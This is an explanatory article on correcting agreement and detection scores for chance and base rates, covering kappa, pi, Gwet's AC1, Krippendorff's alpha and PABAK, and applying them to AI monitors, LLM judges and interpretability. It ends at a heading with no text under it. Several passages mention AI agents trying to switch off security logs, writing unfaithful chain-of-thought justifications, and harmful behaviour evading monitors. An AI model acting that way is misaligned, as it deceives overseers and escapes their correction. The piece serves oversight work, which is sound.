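# Correcting interpretability and oversight scores for chance and base rates

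## What does it mean to correct a score for chance?

Correcting a score for chance means rescaling it to show how much better something did than guessing would have. On the corrected scale, 0 is the result expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect result. A pupil who guesses every answer on a 100-question true-or-false exam gets about 50 right, so a mark of 60 is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect mark, and the corrected score is 0.2. Researchers developed the method mainly to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same material into categories. It has since spread to medicine and machine learning, and it is now relevant to the scores developers use to decide whether to trust the tools that oversee and explain AI systems.

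### What gets scored

A monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's outputs, reasoning or activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs) and flags a property of interest, such as an attempt to switch off a security log. Developers rely on monitors to catch problems in material that people have no time to read, so they need to know how much a monitor misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

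Many monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. That text helps a monitor only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A model can instead settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that researchers test for faithfulness by checking whether the reasoning acknowledges factors that demonstrably influenced the answer. The scores matter more now than a year ago. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. Davies and Bearman also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure these properties in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

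An AI judge is a language model that grades or labels the outputs of other models against a set of criteria. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Judges need to be scored too, because their mistakes affect every result based on their grades.

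The remaining two objects come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Both are hypotheses about how a model works. Because it is easy to come up with a hypothesis that looks convincing, researchers score them, for example by measuring how well the features reproduce the activations or how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit runs.

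### A monitor's verdicts against the truth

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs of an AI agent, and investigators then check every run to establish which ones contained misbehaviour. The counts here are invented.

| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Monitor stayed silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that belong to the class of interest, 50 runs in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the monitor flagged, 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it left alone, 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Observed agreement is the share of all cases on which the monitor's label matched the true one, 40 + 855 of 1,000, or 89.5%.

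So this monitor is right on about nine runs in ten, even though seven in ten of its alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right more often, on 95% of the runs.

Medical researchers use the same table to assess diagnostic tests, where a single high score can mislead. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test was PSA density, the level of a protein in the blood divided by the size of the prostate. At the chosen cutoff, it caught 489 of the 499 clinically significant cancers, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, so its specificity was 16%. Most of the 98% comes from flagging so many men, because a test that flagged the same number at random would have caught 87% of the cancers. Precision was 26%, and 23%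 of all the men had clinically significant cancer, so a doctor learned very little from a positive result.

A monitor's detection rate can mislead in the same way when read alone. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the proportion of harmful behaviours that evade monitoring, which is 1 minus sensitivity. This is a sensible request, but the figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a monitor that flagged every run would score zero, the best possible result.

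These measures also depend on the cutoff. When the researchers raised the PSA cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. When they lowered it to 0.05, sensitivity was 99.6% and specificity was 3%. For monitors that give each case a suspicion score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids committing to one cutoff. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5 whatever the base rate, so an AUROC of 0.75 is only halfway from guessing to perfection. Precision does change with the base rate, even when the monitor stays the same, and this becomes a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare.

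### The correction

The general formula is short:

corrected score = (observed score − null baseline) / (maximum score − null baseline)

The null baseline is the score that something without the property under test would get. The numerator of the fraction is the monitor's score minus this baseline, and the denominator is the highest possible score minus the baseline.

To correct the observed agreement of 89.5%, we can compare the real monitor with one that flags the same share of runs, 13.5%, but picks them at random. The random monitor would flag a misbehaving run in 0.135 × 0.05, or about 0.7%, of all cases, and stay silent on a harmless run in 0.865 × 0.95, or about 82.2%. Its expected agreement with the truth is therefore about 82.9%, and the real monitor's corrected score is (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.39. This means the real monitor's agreement is about 39% of the way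 from the random monitor's to perfect agreement. This version of the correction is called Cohen's kappa, and it is both the most widely used and the most disputed.

The program that never raises an alarm gets a corrected score of 0, as it should. Shuffling its verdicts among the runs would change nothing, so its null baseline equals its observed agreement of 95%. A teaching page on kappa, the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, has a similar case, in which an observer who answers "No" to everything agrees with a colleague 80% of the time and gets a kappa of 0. A score below 0 means that the monitor did worse than the baseline.

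The maximum in the formula is also a choice. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, point out that Cohen considered two versions. In one, the maximum is 1, so the corrected score reaches 1 only when the two sets of labels are identical. In the other, the maximum is the highest agreement that the totals allow. The invented monitor raised 135 alarms when only 50 runs were bad, so at least 85 alarms had to be wrong and agreement could not exceed 91.5%. Using that figure as the maximum raises the corrected score from 0.39 to 0.77. For a monitor, a maximum of 1 seems right, since raising too many alarms is one of the faults the score should reflect.

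### The null model is an assumption

Every corrected score depends on a null model, an assumption about what an uninformative rater, monitor or explanation would do. The calculation above assumed that an uninformative monitor would raise alarms at random, as often as the real one does. That assumption doesn't follow from the counts, and other assumptions give very different results for the same monitor and the same 89.5%.

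| What the uninformative monitor does | Its expected agreement | Corrected score of the real monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin for each run | 50% | 0.79 |
| Raises alarms at random on 13.5% of runs | 82.9% | 0.39 |
| Never raises an alarm | 95% | −1.10 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. What differs is the idea of what it means to know nothing.

Early methods of correcting for chance differed mainly in this assumption. Bennett and colleagues in 1954 assumed that every category is equally likely. Scott in 1955 used the rate at which the two raters together chose each category, and Cohen in 1960 used a separate rate for each rater. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, applies all three methods to an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects and use both categories about equally often. The corrected scores are 0.50, 0.50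 and 0.51. The choice of method hardly matters when the categories are balanced, but it matters a great deal when one label is rare. Rare labels should be expected in the oversight of AI systems because most runs are harmless.

Disputes about corrections are therefore mostly about the null model. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, observe that the leading indices share one formula and that the debates are "ultimately about rater behavior". They object that the popular indices make sense only if raters deliberately guess as much as they can, whereas real raters guess reluctantly, when a case is hard.

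Sometimes a reader cannot correct a score for chance because the necessary figures are missing. The University of York page describes a panel that reviewed whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Reviewers choosing at random would have agreed on 50% of cases if they each called half the operations appropriate, and on 68% if they each called 80% appropriate. At 80%, the lowest pair would have done worse than chance. The published report did not give the share of operations the reviewers called appropriate, so readers could not tell whether the ratings had any validity.

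The choice of null model also matters when the thing under test is an algorithm. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, studied scores for the similarity of two clusterings, which are ways of sorting the same data into groups. The usual null model shuffles items among groups of fixed sizes, but K-means, a very common clustering method, fixes only the number of groups and lets their sizes vary. When Gates and Ahn changed the null model to allow for this, the ranking of which clusterings were most alike could change drastically. They warn that a null model may be "not random enough", so that the random cases still contain the structure under test, or "too random", so that they resemble nothing that would come up in practice. Both risks apply when testing an SAE. A dictionary of random directions may be so unlike a learned one that beating it proves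 little, while a dictionary that borrows too much from the trained model may still contain the structure under test.

A baseline need not involve randomness. Davies and Bearman, for example, ask developers to report how much detection improves when a monitor can read the chain of thought as well as the agent's actions. The baseline is a competent monitor that sees only the actions. This is the right baseline for deciding whether the chain of thought is worth preserving, whereas a coin flip would be useless for that decision.

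Null models usually take some of their inputs from the data, as the 13.5% did above. Lippitt and colleagues show that an uninformative rater's corrected score can then average something other than 0, although people tend to assume it will average 0. In one of their examples, the corrected score can't rise above 0, whatever the data.

### Above chance, far above chance, and good enough

People reading a corrected score often fail to separate three questions: whether the result is above chance, how far above chance it is, and whether it is good enough to use. The three answers differ for the prostate data.

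The test did better than chance. If it had carried no information, about 63 of the 273 men it cleared would have had clinically significant cancer. Only 10 did, and that gap is too large to be luck. But the test was not far above chance. Its results matched the biopsy for 35% of the men, compared with the 30% expected from random flagging at the same rate, and its corrected score is only 0.07. It may still have been good enough for its purpose. The researchers had chosen the cutoff so that doctors could rely on a negative result, and 96% of the men the test cleared were free of clinically significant cancer, against 77% of the whole group. Whether it is worth missing 10 cancers to spare 273 men a biopsy is a medical and moral judgement that rescaling the score cannot settle.

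Statistical significance shows only that a result is above chance, and a large sample can make even a tiny advantage significant. In an example on the University of York page, ten analysts classified 40 statements from family discussions, and their kappa was 0.43, nearly 20 standard errors above 0. This rules out guessing, but whether 0.43 is high enough depends, according to the page, on what the ratings are for.

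Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as Honda and Ohyama (2020) note in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The invented monitor's kappa of 0.39 is "fair" on this scale, but the monitor misses one misbehaving run in five. That might be tolerable if several other checks back it up, but would be alarming if it were the only safeguard.

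A good score can also come from comparing against the wrong reference ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an AI judge rate 1,600 news summaries and compared its ratings with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A correlation is already 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated, so there was no chance agreement to remove. The crowdworkers were not guessing either, since each one's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the others' ratings. Their ratings varied with the news article but showed no detectable link to which system had written the summary, so despite being consistent they were no help in finding out which system wrote the best summaries.

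## Why can two raters who agree on 94% of cases have a kappa near zero?

Kappa can be near zero when both raters give almost every case the same label, because labelling at random at the same rates would produce about as much agreement. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters label each of 125 participants plus or minus.

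| | Rater B: plus | Rater B: minus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: plus | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: minus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agree on 118 of the 125 cases, so their observed agreement is 94.4%. Their kappa is −0.02, which is slightly worse than chance. Statisticians have argued for more than thirty years about whether a result like this reflects a flaw in kappa or fairly describes the data.

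### Working out kappa and pi

Cohen's kappa and its older relative, Scott's pi, both apply the general correction formula to observed agreement (p_o), with chance agreement (p_e) as the null baseline and 1 as the maximum:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

They differ only in p_e. Let a be the share of cases that rater A labels plus, b the share that rater B labels plus, and m the average of the two. Then

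kappa: p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

pi: p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

In the example, a is 123/125, or 0.984, and b is 120/125, or 0.960. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.9446 for plus and 0.0006 for minus, a total of 0.9453. Observed agreement is 0.9440, so kappa is (0.9440 − 0.9453) / (1 − 0.9453), or −0.023. For pi, m is 0.972 and chance agreement is 0.9456, so pi is −0.029.

Raters who labelled at random at these rates would agree on 118.16 cases on average, and the real raters agreed on 118. Perfect agreement is fewer than seven cases above chance, so each case has a large effect on kappa. If the raters had kept the same totals but agreed on one minus, they would have agreed on 120 cases and kappa would have been 0.27. If they had agreed on two minuses, kappa would have been 0.56.

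### How kappa depends on prevalence

Gwet also derives how kappa changes with prevalence when the raters' sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Suppose the prevalence is p, each rater has a sensitivity and a specificity of s = 0.9, and their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on a case doesn't change the chance that the other is also mistaken.

The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability s² + (1 − s)². With s = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, whatever the prevalence p. Each rater labels a case positive with probability q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s), the sum of true positives and false alarms. At a prevalence of 10%, q is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Chance agreement is then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.705, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.39.

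| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Pi has the same values as kappa here because both raters use the positive label equally often. Two much better raters, each right 99% of the time, would still have a kappa of only 0.49 at a prevalence of 1%.

Putting the steps together gives a single formula:

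kappa = (2s − 1)² p(1 − p) / [(2s − 1)² p(1 − p) + s(1 − s)]

The numerator is the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between cases. The denominator adds s(1 − s), the variation that comes from the raters' mistakes. At a prevalence of 50%, real differences contribute 0.16 and mistakes contribute 0.09. At 1%, mistakes still contribute 0.09, but real differences contribute only 0.006.

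Like other measures of reliability, kappa compares the error in a measurement with the spread of the things measured. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, explain this with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram matters little for adults, whose weights run from about 50 kg to over 100 kg. The same error would make the scales unsuitable for newborn babies, whose weights vary much less, from about 1.5 to 5 kg. De Vet and colleagues call observed agreement an absolute measure and kappa a relative one.

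The derivation depends on its assumptions. Gwet notes that observed agreement also changes with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity differ. The assumption that raters' errors are independent is more worrying, and *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (Thompson and Walter, 1988) cautions that it may not hold. If two raters misread the same confusing cases in the same way, their agreement and kappa both rise, although neither rater has become more accurate.

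### The two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti made these problems widely known in 1990, when they described two paradoxes of kappa. The first, which Gwet's table shows, is that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one label is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a recent example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", observed agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

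The second paradox is that raters who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than raters who use them at the same rate. Here are two invented pairs of raters, each rating 100 cases.

| | Both plus | Only A plus | Only B plus | Both minus | Observed agreement | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second pair | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

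The first pair both label 70 cases plus. In the second pair, A labels 90 cases plus and B only 50. The second pair seem to disagree more about what the label means, yet their kappa is four times as high. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that raters with similar totals usually have more agreement expected by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a lower kappa. Chance agreement is 58% for the first pair and 50% for the second. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat this as the opposite of what a measure of agreement should do.

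The second pair's higher kappa has some justification, though. In that pair, A labels plus every case that B does, so the two could be ranking the cases in the same order and drawing the line in different places. Their 60% agreement is the most that their totals allow. Their labels are more closely associated than the first pair's, even if the raters are not interchangeable. According to Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff objects to kappa because raters in a reliability study should be interchangeable, whereas kappa's chance term reflects each rater's own preference for a label. Pi averages the two raters' rates, so it is the same for both pairs. It does not resolve the first paradox, and in Gwet's table it is even lower than kappa.

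Xie gives a formula that covers both paradoxes:

kappa = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The prevalence index (PI) is the share of cases that both raters label positive minus the share that both label negative. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the raters' rates of positive labels. For any fixed observed agreement below 100%, kappa falls as PI moves away from 0 and rises as BI increases. In Gwet's table, PI is 0.944 and BI is only 0.024, so the low kappa is almost entirely due to prevalence, which is the first paradox.

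### Is the low value a mistake?

Gwet argues that kappa and pi use a chance-agreement term that is "ill-estimated" when prevalence is near 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that raters guess on only some cases, but kappa's chance term treats every label as a guess. For the 125 participants, that term is 94.5%, as if luck could account for all of the raters' agreement, when they may have recognised that most participants were plus. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* also argues that kappa "cannot give credit for agreement due to expertise".

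The critics can point out that the chance term is largest for the raters who guess least, which is the reverse of what an estimate of guessing should show. At a prevalence of 1%, two raters who never make a mistake have a chance agreement of 0.98. Two raters who are right only 60% of the time have a chance agreement of 0.52, because their many errors spread their labels more evenly. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, report that a controlled experiment and a simulation both found the same pattern in Krippendorff's alpha, whose estimate of chance agreement fell as the task got harder. Alpha nearly equals pi for two raters and more than about 20 cases. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has a chance term that falls as one label becomes rare.

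Defenders of kappa and related measures interpret zero differently. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, writes that alpha is zero when observers are "unable to distinguish among units" or assign values at random in the proportions found in the data. On this interpretation, chance agreement is a benchmark for what raters could achieve without telling any case from another. It need not match how often they actually guessed, which answers much of the complaint about guessing.

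Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda, whom Xie quotes, say that a kappa of 0 can mean either that the raters fail to detect the differences between patients or that the patients hardly differ. They call this "not a flaw in kappa". Xie also reports Vach's 2005 argument that kappa should depend on how often the raters use each label, since that is what it corrects for, and that its dependence on the true prevalence is negligible. That dependence is negligible only when prevalence is in the middle of the range. For raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, kappa is 0.64 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.60 at 30% and 0.07 at 1%.

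Krippendorff gives the bluntest defence of such near-zero scores. Gwet (2013) quotes it at length in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* to attack it. In Krippendorff's example, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but in a different person, so the doctors agree on 998 of the 1,000 people and kappa is −0.001. Krippendorff calls such a test "totally unreliable indeed" and says that nobody sensible would trust a doctor who treated patients based on it.

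Gwet replies that a measure of agreement has to be high when raters agree, and that a test's ability to detect a rare trait should be measured separately, with the odds ratio. Gwet also reverses the example, so that the disease is common and each doctor finds just one healthy person in 1,000, again a different one. Kappa is as low as before, although the doctors have correctly identified the same 998 patients.

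I don't think the reversed example works, because the data can't justify the word "correctly". A faulty test that came up positive for nearly everyone, with an occasional random negative, would produce the same counts. The odds ratio doesn't show agreement beyond chance either. It is 0 in both doctors' examples and in the table of 125, whereas it would be 1 if the two sets of labels were unrelated and above 1 if they tended to match.

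The same test applies to the table of 125. One rater used the minus label twice and the other used it five times, never on the same participant. If they had assigned those labels at random, there would have been no overlap 92% of the time, so the table gives no evidence that they can tell a minus from a plus. Yarnold (2016), in *ODA vs. π and κ*, describes the paradox in terms of this empty cell, the one for cases that both raters label negative. Gwet, by contrast, says that one would expect these raters to have high reliability.

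The table doesn't prove that the raters are bad, either. If all 125 participants were truly plus, rater A was right about 98% of them and rater B about 96%. If the seven disputed participants were all truly minus, A correctly identified two of them and B five. Kraemer and colleagues describe both possibilities, and kappa is −0.02 in each. The defenders are right that the data give no evidence that the raters can tell cases apart, but the low kappa doesn't show that they lack this ability.

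Real data can contain both possibilities. In Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04. One evaluator answered "individual" for every trial, which is enough to make that evaluator's kappa with either colleague 0. The 95% confidence interval for the overall kappa ran from −1 to 1, so kappa provided almost no information on this question. On the type of trial design, agreement was 72% and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues regard both kappas as misleadingly low, but they also say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one, so the low kappa for trial design reflected a real weakness.

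A shortage of rare cases cannot explain every low kappa. Feng and Zhao say that the paradox persists even when a sample contains enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria, and the earlier derivation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two raters, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, label 100,000 cases at a prevalence of 1%. Each rater catches about 900 of the 1,000 positive cases, which is plenty of evidence that they can tell the classes apart. Kappa is still 0.07, because each rater also raises about 9,900 false alarms, so most of their positive labels are wrong. The low kappa fairly reflects the quality of those labels in that population, but it is a poor measure of the raters' skill.

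### Agreement on each class

Much of the trouble comes from asking one number to describe two classes. Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy, as Shankar and Bangdiwala recount, was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. De Vet and colleagues recommend the same measure, which they trace back to Dice in 1945. For either class, it is

class-specific agreement = 2 × (cases both raters put in the class) / (A's total for the class + B's total for the class)

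For the plus class in Gwet's table this is 2 × 118 / (123 + 120), or 0.97. For the minus class it is 2 × 0 / (2 + 5), or 0. Each figure estimates how likely one rater is to give a case that label if the other rater does. The 0 shows that the raters never agreed on a minus case, which neither the 94% agreement nor the kappa of −0.02 makes clear. People labelling an AI agent's runs usually need to know how well raters agree on misbehaviour, the rare class.

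The measure is also useful when the rare class isn't empty. De Vet and colleagues constructed two sets of counts to resemble a study in which rheumatologists looked for joint damage in 46 pairs of radiographs. Observed agreement was 83% in both sets, but kappa was 0.45 in one and 0.63 in the other. In the first set, about 80% of the ratings were "progression", and agreement was 0.89 on progression and 0.56 on no progression. In the second, about 37% of the ratings were "progression", and agreement was 0.76 on progression and 0.86 on no progression. A doctor can use these figures directly, and can see that the raters in the first set had more trouble agreeing on patients who had not got worse.

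Class-specific agreement still depends on prevalence. For the raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, agreement on the positive class is 0.82 when prevalence is 50%, 0.50 when it is 10% and 0.17 when it is 1%. De Vet and colleagues accept this because a colleague really is less likely to confirm a rare diagnosis than a common one.

The measure also does not remove chance. If the raters in Gwet's table labelled at random, each at their own rates, their agreement would be about 0.97 on the plus class and 0.02 on the minus class, so the observed 0.97 is no better than chance. Correcting either class's observed agreement with the usual formula gives −0.023, the same value as kappa. In any table with two raters and two labels, correcting the agreement on either class for chance gives the same result as correcting the overall agreement. The separate figures are informative because they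 are uncorrected, and they are worth reporting alongside kappa.

Gwet doesn't dispute their value. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) treats agreement on a particular class as a specific question, which a summary coefficient isn't designed to measure. When there are more than two categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises researchers to calculate a kappa for each one, because the overall kappa can hide a low value.

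The zero for the minus class is based on only seven labels, and one shared minus would have raised it to 0.29. De Vet and colleagues say that the full table gives the best information, and publishing it takes only four counts. Researchers would need to show the raters more true minus cases to find out whether they can recognise a minus. But the kappa from that enriched sample would not apply to ordinary cases, because the same two raters can score 0.64 in a balanced sample and 0.07 in a sample where one case in a hundred is positive.

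## What do the alternatives to kappa assume, and how do they do when tested?

The main alternatives to kappa keep the general correction formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Each estimate relies on an assumption about what raters do when they don't know the answer. That assumption greatly affects the corrected score for the table of 125 participants, in which two raters agreed on 94.4% of cases but never agreed on a minus rating.

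| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value on the table | Value if the labels were shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.945 | −0.023 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.945 | −0.025 | about 0 |
| Bennett's S, or PABAK | 0.500 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.054 | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| Maximum-likelihood kappa | 0.056 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

The last column shows roughly what each coefficient would be if someone shuffled each rater's labels among the participants, so that the labels carried no information about individual cases. S, AC1 and maximum-likelihood kappa would all be slightly higher than for the real labels. Much of the dispute over these coefficients is about whether that is a fault.

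### S and PABAK

Bennett's S assumes that a rater who doesn't know the answer picks each of the q categories equally often. Two such raters agree on 1/q of cases, so

S = (p_o − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

With two categories, this is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.888 for the table. Holley and Guilford's G-index and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient use the same chance term.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, gives the same value. It replaces the two agreement counts with their average, does the same for the two disagreement counts, and then calculates kappa. The table's 118 shared pluses and no shared minuses become 59 of each, and the disagreements become 3.5 and 3.5. Chance agreement in the altered table is 50%, so the result is again 0.888. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out that PABAK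 depends only on observed agreement. PABAK therefore can't distinguish raters who agreed on 59 minuses from raters who agreed on none, so it can't settle the doubt here about whether the raters can agree on minuses.

S also depends on how many labels the form offers, including any that nobody uses. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of cases and each use the form's two labels equally often. Their S and kappa are both 0.60. If the form had included a third label that neither rater chose, S would be 0.70 and kappa would still be 0.60.

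### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, and D_e is the rate expected between two labels drawn at random from all the raters' labels. The two raters produced 250 labels, 243 pluses and 7 minuses. Two labels drawn from that pool differ with probability 2 × 243 × 7 / (250 × 249), or 5.47%. The raters disagreed on 5.60% of cases, so alpha is −0.025. Scott's pi is calculated the same way, except that the first label is put back before the second is drawn, so the two coefficients are close.

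Researchers often choose alpha because it works with any number of raters, ordered categories and missing labels, but it does not avoid the prevalence problem. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting text, reports alpha separately for passages that must be redacted and passages that are harmless, but only to show how this method fails. Almost all the labels within each type were the same, so alpha could be low even when raters agreed. The paper uses a different measure instead.

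### Gwet's AC1

Gwet assumes, more plausibly, that raters know the answer to the textbook cases and flip a fair coin for the rest. An agreement is due to chance if at least one rater guessed, and a guess matches the other rater's label half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of cases in which at least one rater guessed.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' rates of plus labels. This quantity is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Halving it gives

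AC1: p_e = 2m(1 − m)

For the table, m is 0.972, the estimated share of guessed cases is 10.9%, and chance agreement is 5.4%. AC1 is then (0.944 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054), or 0.941. According to *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, AC1 is meant to estimate how often the raters agree on the cases that remain after removing every case on which they agreed by luck.

With two labels, AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1, because AC1 assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to pick either label. AC1 also answers the complaint that kappa treats every label as a guess, since it estimates how often raters guess. However, it bases that estimate on how evenly the labels are split, and an even split suggests guessing only if the true classes are known to be uneven, as Gwet acknowledges. Two perfect raters sorting a balanced sample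 would have an estimated guessing rate of 100%. Their AC1 would still be 1, because perfect agreement always gives 1, but the same overestimate would lower the scores of imperfect raters.

Coefficients based on similar assumptions about guessing can give different values. Aickin's alpha, from 1990, also confines guessing to hard cases, but lets raters favour some labels when they guess. It estimates the share of all cases, including lucky agreements, on which raters agree for a reason. The handbook chapter applies these methods to 100 patients with back pain, whom two clinicians sorted into three syndromes with 65% agreement. Kappa was 0.32, Aickin's alpha 0.40 and AC1 0.53.

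AC1's chance term depends on how often raters use each label, because its formula contains m. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* wrongly describes the term as independent of this. Prevalence affects AC1 in the opposite direction to kappa. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language-model systems labelled company filings for whether they stated a debt-covenant threshold. When a change in the rule for which documents counted made positive labels somewhat more common, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, and AC1 fell for all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. The opposite signs came entirely from the chance terms, so a reader who saw only one coefficient could not have told from it whether the systems had become more or less consistent.

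### Maximum-likelihood kappa

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover et al., 2024) replaces Gwet's approximation with a direct estimate. It assumes that a share r of cases is hard and that both raters flip a coin on those cases. The raters then disagree on half of the hard cases and on no others. The value of r that makes the data most probable is twice the observed rate of disagreement.

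Lucky agreements should be as common as disagreements, because two coins match as often as they differ. Chance agreement is therefore 1 − p_o, and the coefficient is

maximum-likelihood kappa = [p_o − (1 − p_o)] / [1 − (1 − p_o)] = 2 − 1/p_o

For the table, this is 2 − 1/0.944, or 0.941. The result is very close to AC1 because the raters never agreed on a minus. When raters never agree on a rare label, AC1's chance term almost equals the rate of disagreement.

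The formula depends only on observed agreement. With two labels, S and maximum-likelihood kappa always rank pairs of raters in the same order as raw agreement does, so they rescale raw agreement without adding information. The same is true of the "true" reliability that Gwet tried to estimate in 2008. Gwet lets each rater guess independently, but there are still as many lucky agreements as disagreements, and the target again works out as 2 − 1/p_o. Someone who accepts the coin-flipping assumption can therefore calculate the target directly from p_o, without using m as AC1 does.

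Westover and colleagues also say that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. Their proof shows this for r and then puts the average value of r into the formula for kappa. That last step doesn't work, because the formula is a curve. Suppose two equally likely samples have agreement of 60% and 80%. The coefficient is 0.33 in one and 0.75 in the other, an average of 0.54, but at the average agreement of 70% it is 0.57. The estimator is therefore too low on average, by about

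(1 − P) / (N × P²)

where P is the true rate of agreement and N is the number of cases. With 100 cases and a true agreement of 70%, the shortfall is only 0.006. With 10 cases an exact calculation gives about 0.08. The error in the proof matters little for samples of reasonable size.

Their criticism of AC1 makes a more serious mistake. They state that the error in AC1's chance term doesn't depend on how the easy cases divide between the two classes, but their expression for that error holds only if all the easy cases belong to one class. If raters guess on 20% of cases, so that the model's true reliability is 0.89, AC1 is 0.88 when every easy case is a plus and 0.80 when the easy cases are evenly split. Gwet's paper had already found that AC1 is least accurate near a prevalence of 50%.

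### When the ratings are unrelated

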